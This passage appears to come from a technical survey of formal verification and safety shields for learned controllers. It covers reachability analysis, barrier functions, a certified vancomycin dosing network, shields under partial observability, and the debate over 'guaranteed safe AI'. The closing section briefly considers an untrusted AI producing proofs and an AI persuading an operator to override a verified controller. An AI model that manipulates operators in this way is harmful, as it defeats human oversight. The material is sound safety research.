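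The calculation checks every state and action, and it must finish because each round removes at least one state from a finite list. If states and actions are real numbers, it can't check them all and isn't guaranteed to finish. Rounding doesn't help much when the state contains many numbers. Rounding each of the 13 numbers in Fox and colleagues' insulin simulator to one of ten levels would still leave ten trillion states to check.

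### Substitutes for continuous states and actions

One substitute is to discretise in a way that keeps the proof valid. A designer divides the state space into boxes and treats each box as a single state. For each box and action, the designer lists every box that the system could reach from any point in the starting box. The designer must be able to bound the system's movement, including between decisions, since a car could hit something and be past it by the next step. Large boxes make the shield too cautious, because one losing point can rule out a whole box. Smaller boxes are more accurate, but the designer needs many more of them.

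Another substitute replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one:

$$a_{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_{a\in A_{\text{safe}}(x)}\lVert a-a_{\text{proposed}}\rVert.$$

Engineers call this projection. Sarkar's cap on insulin doses works the same way, because the cap is the permitted dose nearest to any excessive one. Projection assumes that the designer knows the set of safe actions $A_{\text{safe}}(x)$, that this set is never empty, and that a computer can find the nearest point in it before the next decision.

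A barrier function can supply that set. It is a smooth function $h$ that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe region. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial, give the condition for a system that moves according to $\dot x=f(x,u)$:

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot f(x,u)\ \ge\ -\alpha\,h(x).$$

The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. The condition lets $h$ fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero. If $h$ is a car's distance from a wall and the controller can set the car's speed freely, the speed must stay below $\alpha$ times the distance. With $\alpha=0.5$ per second, the limit is 10 metres a second at 20 metres and 1 metre a second at 2 metres, so the car never reaches the wall.

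Real cars can't change speed instantly. A better barrier for a car with speed $v$ and maximum braking $b$ is

$$h=d-\frac{v^2}{2b},$$

the distance to the wall minus the distance the car needs to stop. This $h$ reaches zero exactly where full braking only just avoids a crash, so it marks the edge of the losing set. For more complicated systems, finding a suitable $h$ is the hard part. The condition also has to hold at every moment, so a controller that acts only every five minutes needs an extra margin.

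Checking a proposed $h$ is easier. If the action enters the dynamics linearly, the left side of the condition is always largest at one of the extreme actions, such as full braking or full acceleration. A verifier therefore only has to show that, in every safe state, at least one extreme action meets the condition.

### Following a set of states through a neural network

Reachability analysis checks in advance whether a network controller is safe without a shield or projection correcting it as it runs. The analysis starts with a box containing all the starting states and repeats three operations for each time step: bound the actions the network could choose anywhere in the current set, calculate where those actions could take the system, and enclose the result in a new set. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe for the number of time steps analyzed.

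To bound a network's output, a verifier replaces each curved or bent function inside it with straight lines above and below. The common ReLU unit outputs its input $z$ if that is positive and zero otherwise. If $z$ lies between −1 and 3, the output is at most

$$0.75\,(z+1).$$

This line is exact at both ends but gives 0.75 at $z=0$, where the true output is 0. Combining such lines through all the layers bounds the action above and below by linear functions of the state.

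Bounds that are functions of the state, rather than two fixed numbers, can keep the verifier's estimate much closer to the true range. Suppose that $x$ lies between −1 and 1, that the controller chooses $u=-x$, and that the next state is $x+u/2$. The true range halves at each step. A verifier that recorded only that $u$ lies between −1 and 1 would compute a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for the next state. After ten steps, its range would be about 58 times as wide as at the start, while the true range would be about a thousandth of its original width.

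If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, the verifier can split the box and bound each part separately. In the ReLU example, splitting at zero makes the bounds exact on both halves. This method, called branch and bound, continues until every part passes, a search finds a real violation, or time runs out. The program α,β-CROWN, which Li and colleagues describe in their tutorial, can process tens of thousands of parts at once on a graphics chip. If time runs out, the result is inconclusive, and the controller may still be safe.

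Some precision disappears even when the bounds on each step are perfect. Suppose that the system turns every state by 45 degrees around the centre of a square. An upright square that encloses the turned one must be $\sqrt2$ times as wide. If the verifier keeps only the new square, it adds the same error at the next step, and after ten steps the square is

$$(\sqrt2)^{10}=32$$

times as wide as the original. The true set has not grown at all. After ten turns of 45 degrees it is even upright again and would fit exactly into the first square.

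Engineers call this wrapping error. Verifiers can reduce it by using tilted shapes, by splitting the set, or by keeping the bounds as functions of the original starting state over many steps. Akinwande and colleagues start with upright boxes because they are quick to compute, then use the bounds that take more computation where the boxes fail to prove safety.

### How far the tools reach

The table shows Akinwande and colleagues' results on eight benchmark problems in which random tests found no violation. CORA is the strongest of the five other programs they tested. All times come from one desktop computer.

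| Problem | Numbers in the state | Network layers | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 of 20 units | 50 | 0.5 s | 60 s |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 3 of 100 | 20 | 0.7 s | 2 s |
| Turning a rigid body | 6 | 3 of 64 | 30 | 3.5 s | Inconclusive |
| Steering a car to a goal | 4 | 1 of 500 | 50 | 79 s | 13 s |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 of 64 | 30 | 865 s | 265 s |
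| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 of 64 | 30 | 106 s | 7 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 of 256 | 40 | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 of 64 | 50 | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |

Network size explains little of the difference. In the car-steering problem, CLIPPER's first pass left only seven of the 500 units uncertain about whether their input was positive, so most of the looseness came from the car's motion. The set of states also rotates as the car turns. CORA was probably faster on the steering and navigation problems because it uses tilted shapes.

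Faster methods can handle larger states. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) bounded the motion of six linked quadrotors, whose state has 72 numbers, over 100 steps in about 0.2 seconds. The position bounds were on average 1.37 times as wide as the range found by simulating 100,000 sampled starting states. This test measured speed and precision over only two seconds of flight, and did not prove that the quadrotors would avoid anything. Over longer flights of a single quadrotor with a neural controller, the bounds became infinite in 42% of runs. Splitting the set of states reduced this to 24%.

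Training can make a controller much easier to verify. The two navigation networks in the table have the same size and task, but CLIPPER verified the one with robust training eight times as fast. In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) computed reachable sets during training and penalised large ones. Two of their controllers behaved almost identically in simulation, but the one trained with the stronger penalty had much tighter bounds. They also trained a network with hidden layers of 24, 48 and 24 units to fly a simplified quadrotor with a six-dimensional state past two obstacles. A single fast pass without splitting was enough to show that it avoided both over 20 steps.

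### Repairing a controller that fails

When a proof fails, developers can retrain the network, but this may create new problems elsewhere. Kresse and colleagues change individual actions instead. Their controllers are logic circuits that divide the state space into cells and give the same action everywhere in a cell. A verifier can therefore use the exact action for each cell and doesn't have to bound a network's output.

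Their method, ReachECO, follows the reachable set forward until it finds a possible violation, then looks for other actions that would keep the system safe. If there are none, it goes back a step and looks for an earlier change that would keep it safe for one step longer. When it can show that no action would help from certain states, it adds them to the losing set to avoid searching them again. Finally, it checks that the changes don't conflict, since each cell can have only one action.

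The result works much like a shield that covers only the cells where the controller needs correcting. In one cruise-control test, repair and verification took an average of 163 seconds without a record of losing states, 29 seconds when ReachECO built the record as it went, and 3 seconds when Kresse and colleagues supplied the exact losing set. In a larger version of the test, with the exact losing set supplied, ReachECO changed about 8% of the cells, while retraining the same controllers until they passed changed 97%.

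ReachECO also certified three controllers for a version of the spacecraft docking problem, following them for more than 850 steps until they docked. Certifying each controller took between 15 and 65 minutes. One needed no changes, another needed changes in five cells, and the third needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. CLIPPER could not verify docking for 40 steps, but it was analysing a conventional network. Choosing a controller with verification in mind may help more than waiting for a better verifier.

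A proof can fail even when the controller is safe. One simulated car avoided every obstacle in 1,000 random tests, but the verifier couldn't rule out a collision at the third step. ReachECO repaired the controller by changing 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the new version passed verification. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the repair prevented rare collisions that the tests had missed or only made up for the verifier's loose bounds.

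### Removing the time limit

An invariant set is a set of states that the system cannot leave once it is inside. If the set contains every starting state and no unsafe ones, the controller is safe forever. The proof is by induction, because the system starts in the set and each step from inside the set ends inside it. This only requires checking single steps, so errors don't build up as they would if we followed the system for thousands of steps. The 40 states left in the wall example form an invariant set under the shield, as do the states where a valid barrier function is at least zero.

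Reachability analysis can find an invariant set by chance. In one of Chaudhury and colleagues' simulations, the box for step 23 lay inside the box for step 22, so the robot could never leave the step 22 box after that step. That box was about 5.5 units long and the goal region was 1 unit wide, so the proof showed that the robot would stay near the goal, but not that it would stop there. A full safety proof would also need the first 22 boxes to miss the obstacles. For all of Kresse and colleagues' repaired cruise controllers, the analysis found an invariant set within 200 steps, so their guarantees have no time limit.

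Designers can also look for an invariant set directly. They choose a function $V$ that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and check that each step from $x$ to $g(x)$ lowers it by at least a fixed fraction $\kappa$:

$$V(g(x))\le(1-\kappa)\,V(x)\quad\text{whenever } V(x)<\rho.$$

Every state with $V(x)<\rho$ then leads to another such state, and the system approaches the target. These states usually form a curved region, but α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes, so Li and colleagues use it to check a box around the region. Each state in the box must either have $V(x)\ge\rho$ or both meet the condition and lead to another state in the box.

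### A certified controller for vancomycin

Vancomycin is an antibiotic for severe infections that can damage the kidneys if the dose is too high and may leave the infection untreated if it is too low. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) trained a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units on 50 simulated patients. Every 12 hours, the network chooses a dose based on the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. They proved that, in a mathematical model of the body, its doses never raise the drug concentration above a safe limit, however many it gives.

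The model treats the body as one volume $V_d$. A dose $D$ enters the blood at rate $k_a$ and leaves it at rate $k_e$, so after time $t$ it contributes

$$C(D,t)=\frac{D\,k_a}{V_d\,(k_a-k_e)}\left(e^{-k_e t}-e^{-k_a t}\right).$$

This rises to a peak at

$$t^*=\frac{\ln(k_a/k_e)}{k_a-k_e}$$

and falls afterwards. For illustration, suppose that $V_d$ is 50 litres, $k_a$ is 1 per hour and $k_e$ is 0.1 per hour. A dose of 500 mg then raises the concentration by at most 7.7 mg per litre, about 2.6 hours after the patient takes it.

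The network has to satisfy one condition. If $c$ is the current concentration, $f(c)$ is the dose it chooses, and $m$ is the peak rise per milligram, then

$$c+m\,f(c)\le C_{\text{safe}}\quad\text{for every } c \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } C_{\text{safe}}.$$

For instance, if the limit is 20 mg per litre and the current level is 12, the level can rise by at most 8, so the dose can be at most about 517 mg.

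The rest of the proof is by induction. The next dose comes after 12 hours, when all the earlier ones have passed their peaks, so their combined level can only fall. The new dose adds at most the difference between that level and the limit, so the total stays below the limit until the following dose, when the same argument applies. The argument would fail if a dose came before the earlier ones had peaked.

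Marabou, a network verifier, checks the condition for every permitted combination of the five inputs. Marabou can do this because the condition is linear in the dose. Rocq, a proof checker, verifies an induction showing that the condition implies safety for any number of doses. The induction holds for all values of the body's constants that satisfy its assumptions, but Marabou has to check the network again for each patient's values.

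The formal theorem counts only the drug from the controller's own doses. Any vancomycin already in the blood affects the first dose but is left out of the total after that. With the numbers above, a patient who started at 10 mg per litre would still have 3 mg per litre left after 12 hours, so the theorem does not rule out exceeding the limit by 3 mg per litre. If the controller measured the full concentration, the leftover drug would be one more falling term, and the same induction should cover it.

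The model also assumes that patients swallow the drug, although hospitals normally give it intravenously for severe infections. Rocq accepts Marabou's result without checking it, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the proof. A controller that never gave vancomycin would also pass. Sirman and colleagues built their network to demonstrate the method, so they did not test whether it treats infections well.

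The same condition could act as a shield, a simple rule that caps any proposed dose at $(C_{\text{safe}}-c)/m$. This would protect the patient in the model even if the network were far too large to verify. Verifying the network in advance shows that it would never propose a dose above the cap.

### Large models and honesty

The vancomycin network has about 9,000 adjustable numbers. OpenVLA, the robot model discussed earlier, has 7 billion, or about 770,000 times as many. Verifiers can handle much larger networks than the vancomycin network when they check a single output and don't follow the system over time. Sirman and colleagues cite a figure of up to 68 million units for Marabou, and α,β-CROWN supports transformers, the design that language models use. Better hardware and methods will probably raise these limits.

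Describing the environment may be harder. Even a simple camera is hard to model, because the model has to specify what the camera would show in every state. In one emergency-braking problem, the state is only the car's speed and its distance from an obstacle, and a second neural network generates the images. Earlier researchers divided the states into cells, and in 39% of them they could neither prove safety nor find a crash. Akinwande and colleagues used 120 hours of GPU time for their experiments on this problem.

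For a coding agent, the model of the environment would have to include the user's computer, every program on it and the other people who use the same systems. Designers can still state some limits precisely, such as a rule that the agent must not write files outside one folder. The operating system can enforce that rule without anyone verifying the language model, much as a dose cap protects a patient whatever the controller does.

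Honesty has no such rule, because nobody has defined it in a form that a verifier could check. A definition would have to specify what the model believes, what its words will lead a particular reader to believe, and which differences between the two count as deception. The rule "never output a false sentence" would forbid honest mistakes and still allow misleading omissions, which Nayebi's truthfulness score also ignores.

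## Do proofs and shields hold when the state is hidden or the environment changes?

The proof for the vancomycin controller holds only if the controller receives the true drug concentration and the patient's body clears the drug as the model describes. Designers can relax both conditions if they can say in advance what might be hidden and how much the environment might change. Allowing for more uncertainty or change makes a proof more likely to cover the real system, but it makes a shield block more actions. Researchers have found workable compromises for simulated trains, a taxiing aircraft and small grid worlds. The main dispute about a proposal called guaranteed safe AI is whether this could work for powerful AI systems.

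### When no action is safe in every possible state

A shield with access to the full state only needs an action that is safe in that state, but when the state is hidden, it needs one action that is safe in every state the agent might be in. Suppose a robot moves along a row of four cells with a pit at each end. At every step it must go left or right, and because the floor is slippery, it travels either one or two cells.

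| Robot's cell | Result of moving left | Result of moving right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pit | 2 or 3 |
| 2 | 1 or pit | 3 or 4 |
| 3 | 2 or 1 | 4 or pit |
| 4 | 3 or 2 | Pit |

If sensors report the robot's cell, a shield can keep it out of the pits forever by allowing only right in cells 1 and 2 and only left in cells 3 and 4. If the robot has no sensors and starts in cell 1, its only safe move is right, which takes it to cell 2 or cell 3, and it can't tell which. Only right is safe in cell 2 and only left is safe in cell 3, so no move is safe in both. If the robot starts in cell 2 or 3, it faces the same problem one move later.

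Knowing which state is more likely doesn't solve this. If the robot slips one time in ten, it has a 90% chance of being in cell 2. Moving right again would then end in the pit only 1% of the time, but a shield meant to rule out all falls must still block the move. A sensor would solve the problem if the robot could use a step to scan its surroundings, because the shield would block both moves until it had done so.

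The set of states the agent might be in is called the belief support. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the set $B$ becomes

$$B'=\{s' : T(s'\mid s,a)>0 \text{ for some } s\in B,\ \text{and } O(o\mid s')>0\}.$$

This update depends on which transitions and observations are possible, but not on how likely they are. A designer can then compute a shield much as before, removing sets of states instead of single states. The computation is difficult because the number of sets grows quickly with the number of cells. Four cells give 15 non-empty sets, and 100 cells give more than $10^{30}$.

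### What cannot be computed

Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that some planning problems with hidden states are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case, however long it runs. One such problem is deciding whether any plan reaches a goal with more than a given probability when the number of steps is unlimited. The result holds even if the planner has a complete and correct model.

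Several restrictions make planning computable again. With a fixed number of steps, there are finitely many histories to consider. With a discount factor, distant rewards matter so little that a computer can find a nearly optimal policy by ignoring them. Designers can also limit the policy to a fixed amount of memory.

Shields use a different restriction. The agent must have zero probability of entering an unsafe state and, if it has a goal, must reach it with probability one. Whether this is achievable depends only on which states the agent might be in, not on how likely each one is, so there are finitely many cases to check. An algorithm can therefore determine whether an agent can reach its goal with certainty, but no algorithm can determine, in general, whether it can do so more than 90% of the time. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding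 under Partial Observability* that even the check for certainty can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

### Shields for agents with partial views

Carr and colleagues combined such shields with standard learning algorithms in six grid worlds. In one, a rover gets noisy readings of its position and battery level. In another, an agent crosses a maze and can observe only whether it has reached a trap or the exit. In a third, an agent with limited sight tries to escape a faster robot and can scan the whole grid instead of moving.

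To build the shield, designers need to know every possible transition, but not the probabilities or rewards. If they only want the agent to avoid unsafe states, their model may include transitions that never happen, as long as it doesn't omit any that do. To guarantee that the agent can also reach its goal, they need a model with no missing or extra transitions.

The table shows the average number of safety violations for one learning algorithm, which trained for 5,000 episodes with at most one violation per episode.

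| Training | Violations during learning | Violations afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

Giving an unshielded agent the belief support as an extra input helped it learn but did not make it safe. Gradually removing the shield suggests that agents can learn most of its restrictions, but the few remaining violations mean the shield's guarantee no longer holds. A shield also doesn't make an agent good at its task. In the escape environment, an agent acting at random reached the exit about 1% of the time without a shield and 8% with one.

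*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) reduces the computation needed for shielding by dividing each environment into parts, such as the quadrants of a grid, and computing a shield for each part. The agent may take only actions that all the relevant shields allow.

| Environment | States | Time for one shield | Time for separate shields |
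|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, size 10 | 101 | 598 s | 55 s |
| Maze, size 20 | 401 | Timed out | 1,605 s |
| Escape, size 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| Interception, size 16 | 49,235 | Timed out | 4,601 s |

The largest environment of known size that the researchers solved has 49,235 states, less than five times the 10,368 that a single shield could handle. Their reported sizes therefore support a smaller improvement than the two orders of magnitude they describe.

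Their theorem proves that any action all the shields allow is safe, but not that such an action exists. If we divided the row of cells in the middle, the shield for the left half would only allow moving right from cell 2, and the shield for the right half would only allow moving left from cell 3. A robot that might be in either cell would have no permitted move.

### Errors in an estimate of the state

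A continuous state has too many possible values to list, but designers can sometimes limit how wrong the controller's estimate of it could be. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, write the system as

$$\dot x=f\big(x,\pi(x+e)\big),\qquad |e|\le\bar e,$$

where the controller $\pi$ acts on an estimate that is wrong by $e$. They treat the error as an opponent that picks the most harmful value within the limits $\bar e$ at every moment. The calculation finds every starting state from which this opponent could cause a failure.

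One of Lin and colleagues' tests involves an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres a second. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula steers it. The aircraft fails if it moves 10 metres or more from the centreline. Lin and colleagues proved that it stays on the runway for 20 seconds if the network's errors remain within limits that cover 99.68% of those in a test set. With limits that cover 99.7%, the same controller could fail. They found other steering settings that were safe at the wider limits.

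The limits cover 99.68% of errors on the test images, but if the network made ten independent estimates a second, there would be a 47% chance that at least one of the 200 estimates in a 20-second run had an error outside them. One large error might do no harm, but the proof would no longer apply. The test images also came from a flight simulator, and errors on a real runway could be larger.

In another test, a rover's position error grows by 0.1 metres each second it drives with its headlights off, and switching them on resets the error to zero. The researchers calculated how long the rover could safely drive in the dark from each state, and used this to switch the lights on only when necessary. The analysis also found many dangerous states that 10,000 random trials from each state had missed.

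This method checks an existing controller and doesn't work out the best action for an agent with a partial view. It would also be hard to apply to the insulin controller. A designer can bound the glucose sensor's error, but a controller that doesn't know about lunch is also uncertain about how glucose will change next. The proof would have to cover both a patient who has just eaten a large meal and one who has eaten nothing. A dose large enough for the meal could be dangerous without it, and giving no dose could leave glucose too high in a patient who has eaten.

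### One proof for a family of environments

A proof applies only to the dynamics in its model. For example, the formula used earlier for a car's stopping distance, $v^2/(2b)$, gives 450 metres for a train that travels at 30 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s². If wet rails reduce the braking to 0.8 m/s², the train needs about 563 metres. A shield computed for dry rails would then let the train get too close to the end of its permitted track to stop in time, even though the proof is still correct for dry rails.

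A designer could assume the worst possible braking from the beginning, but this makes the train slow even in good conditions. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) make one proof for a whole family of environments and narrow the family as measurements arrive. In their train example, the actual acceleration is $\theta u+\varphi$, where $u$ is the commanded acceleration and $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown. If $\theta$ is at least $\underline\theta$, $\varphi$ is at most $\bar\varphi$, and the strongest braking command is $B$, the train is certain to brake at a rate of at least

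$$b=\underline\theta B-\bar\varphi.$$

The proof establishes that the shield is safe for any valid limits that leave $b$ positive, so it doesn't have to be redone when measurements tighten the limits. Suppose $B$ is 1 m/s² and the initial limits are $\underline\theta=0.6$ and $\bar\varphi=0.1$. The shield must then allow 900 metres to stop from 30 m/s. If measurements raise $\underline\theta$ to 0.9 and lower $\bar\varphi$ to 0.05, it needs to allow only 529 metres. The method also requires that tighter limits never turn a safe state into an unsafe one.

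Noisy measurements can produce a wrong limit. The shield therefore adds a margin to each average, which for Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is

$$\frac{z_\varepsilon\,\sigma}{\sqrt n},$$

where $n$ is the number of measurements and $z_\varepsilon$ is chosen so that the limit is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$. If $\sigma$ is 0.1 m/s² and $\varepsilon$ is one in a hundred million, the margin is 0.56 m/s² for one measurement and 0.056 for a hundred.

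Each update uses part of a fixed safety budget. With a total budget of one in a million, the shield could make 100 updates at that level of $\varepsilon$, after which its limits stay fixed. Feng and colleagues prove that the chance of any safety violation in the whole run is at most the initial budget. A learned policy may decide when to use the budget and which measurements to average, but it must decide without seeing their values. Otherwise it could pick the measurements that happened to make the brakes look strong.

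The table shows average returns in four simulated tasks, with the average number of crashes during training in brackets. No agent with a shield crashed.

| Task | No shield | Shield with fixed limits | Adaptive shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train carrying goods over a hill | 8.3 (111) | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Train on unfamiliar, irregular tracks | 10.0 (103) | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 (326) | −5.0 | 4.2 |
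| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 (987) | 4.5 | 6.6 |

Adaptation recovered much or all of the return lost to fixed limits. It helped most in the bridge task, because a shield that never learned where the bridge was could never let the robot cross. The robot learned to approach the river, turn on its lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge. The absence of crashes is consistent with the theorem but can't confirm it, because the budget in three of the tasks was one in ten million per episode and the researchers ran far fewer than ten million episodes.

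The unknown quantity can also vary from place to place. When a train runs on a track of unknown slope, the designer states how much the slope's effect can change per metre, and the limit from each measurement loosens as the train moves away from the place it measured.

The designer would need a similar approach for a patient whose response to insulin drifts over time. If the designer modelled the response as an unknown constant, a limit learned last month would still apply after the patient's body had changed. If the designer instead modelled it as a function of time with a known maximum rate of change, old measurements would gradually count for less. But the guarantee would fail if an illness changed the response faster than that maximum.

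### Shields that learn the dynamics

Other adaptive shields need less detailed equations but give weaker guarantees. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots while varying mass, friction, damping, inertia and gravity between episodes. A prediction model combines a fixed set of learned functions and adjusts the weight on each to fit the robot's recent movements. The shield uses this model to predict the results of several possible actions, usually only one or two steps ahead.

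Conformal prediction sets the safety margin using the sizes of past prediction errors. With 99 past errors and a target failure rate of 2%, the margin is the 98th smallest error. The next error will fall within this margin at least 98% of the time if the errors are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A change in the environment can break this assumption, so the shield keeps adjusting the margin as new errors arrive.

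Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most

$$\delta+\bar\epsilon(1-\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the failure rate of the predictions and $\bar\epsilon$, which lies between 0 and 1, depends on how often the shield fails to find a safe action. Even if it always finds one, a $\delta$ of 2% allows 20 unsafe steps in every 1,000. If $\bar\epsilon$ is large, the bound means little. A shield that looks one step ahead can also let a robot into the losing set.

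In training, the physical parameters ranged from 0.3 to 1.7. In testing, they were outside this range but still between 0.15 and 2.5, and there were more obstacles. The shield, combined with a penalty on risky actions during training, generally balanced reward and safety better than six other methods, even though those methods received the true parameters. The shield added 5% to 45% to the running time.

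In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) instead count how often each transition happens and recompute the shield as their estimates improve. Suppose the data so far suggest that an action carries a 10% to 30% risk, and the designer accepts up to 20%. A cautious shield blocks the action, but then the agent can't collect the data that might show that it's safe enough. An optimistic shield allows the action, although the true risk may be 30%.

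In *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) argues that a change can be dangerous simply because it happens faster than an agent can adapt. The method forecasts how far the environment will shift and compares this with the largest shifts from which the agent has recovered. If the forecast shift is larger, the agent gets a penalty for risky actions in training, and a shield applies a stricter limit on risk.

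In a simulated motorway merge, over the 1,000 steps after a change in traffic, the full method reduced the violation rate from 6.9% to 4.4%, and the shield alone reduced it to 5.1%. But the shield alone did better than the full method in the worst 1,000-step stretch (3.4% against 5.4%) and from 3,000 to 5,000 steps after a change (3.1% against 4.0%).

These results don't establish that adaptation speed is a useful warning sign. The traffic had a 50% chance of changing at every step, so each 1,000-step window contained about 500 changes and could not show how the agent recovered from a single change. Tomashevskiy also did not test an ordinary shield that ignored the forecasts, or report how well the cars did their task. More timid driving might also have reduced violations.

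| Method | What may change | What must stay fixed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Unknown quantities, within stated limits | The form of the equations, the limits and the type of measurement noise | A cap on the chance of any violation in the whole run |
| Kwon and colleagues | Physical parameters, such as friction | The new dynamics must fit the learned functions, and recent errors must be a good guide to the next | A bound on the average rate of violations |
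| Brorholt and colleagues | Only the estimated probabilities | The true probabilities and the list of possible transitions | A limit on estimated risk over a set number of steps, where an action can meet it |
| Tomashevskiy | Traffic conditions | Changes must be predictable, and the agent must recover as well as it did before | No firm guarantee |

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and others, proposes a framework that aims to make much more powerful systems safe with the same approach. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in that model.

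The argument for this approach is strongest when an AI is too capable for people to evaluate, because a proof covers every situation in the model, not only those someone thought to test. Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one, so people could use a proof written by an AI they don't trust.

The main objection is that nobody can build an accurate enough world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs establish facts about symbols, not about the physical world. To prove that a new molecule is harmless, we would need a far more detailed model of the human body than any that exists, as well as measurements of the particular person's body. We would also need to specify "harm", which is about as hard to define precisely as honesty.

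Carr and colleagues' result on avoiding unsafe states suggests that a world model doesn't have to be accurate if it is broad enough, because impossible transitions in the model don't invalidate the shield. But a missing transition can, and designers are likely to miss some in a world that contains other people and AI systems. A broad model can also keep an agent from completing its task, as when the robot looking for the bridge was safe with fixed limits but could not cross the river.

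Supporters can also accept a small, known probability of failure, as Feng and colleagues do with their safety budget. They then don't have to be certain about every quantity. They still need a correct family of models, because the one-in-ten-million budget covers unlucky measurements but not an effect that the equations leave out.

Another proposal is to compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simple backup controller when they disagree. This works well for a train, which can brake, but less well if the mismatch becomes visible only after the damage is done, or if no backup action is safe in every state the system might be in.

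A more promising reply is to limit the AI to narrow tasks whose outputs people can verify. For example, a powerful AI could design a controller for a power grid, and engineers could verify the controller instead of the AI. Better automated theorem proving would make such projects easier, though it wouldn't show that the model of the grid was right. The disagreement is then about how much useful work people could get from AI through tasks this narrow.

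Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop tools for this approach. The technical results from 2025 and 2026 described above are still a long way from a general world model. Lin and colleagues' aircraft has a state of three numbers, Carr and colleagues' largest environment of known size has fewer than 50,000 states, and Feng and colleagues' method relies on experts to write the equations for each task. None of these models includes people whom an AI could persuade. A proof that a controller's commands keep a power grid stable would not cover a message that convinces an operator to override those commands.
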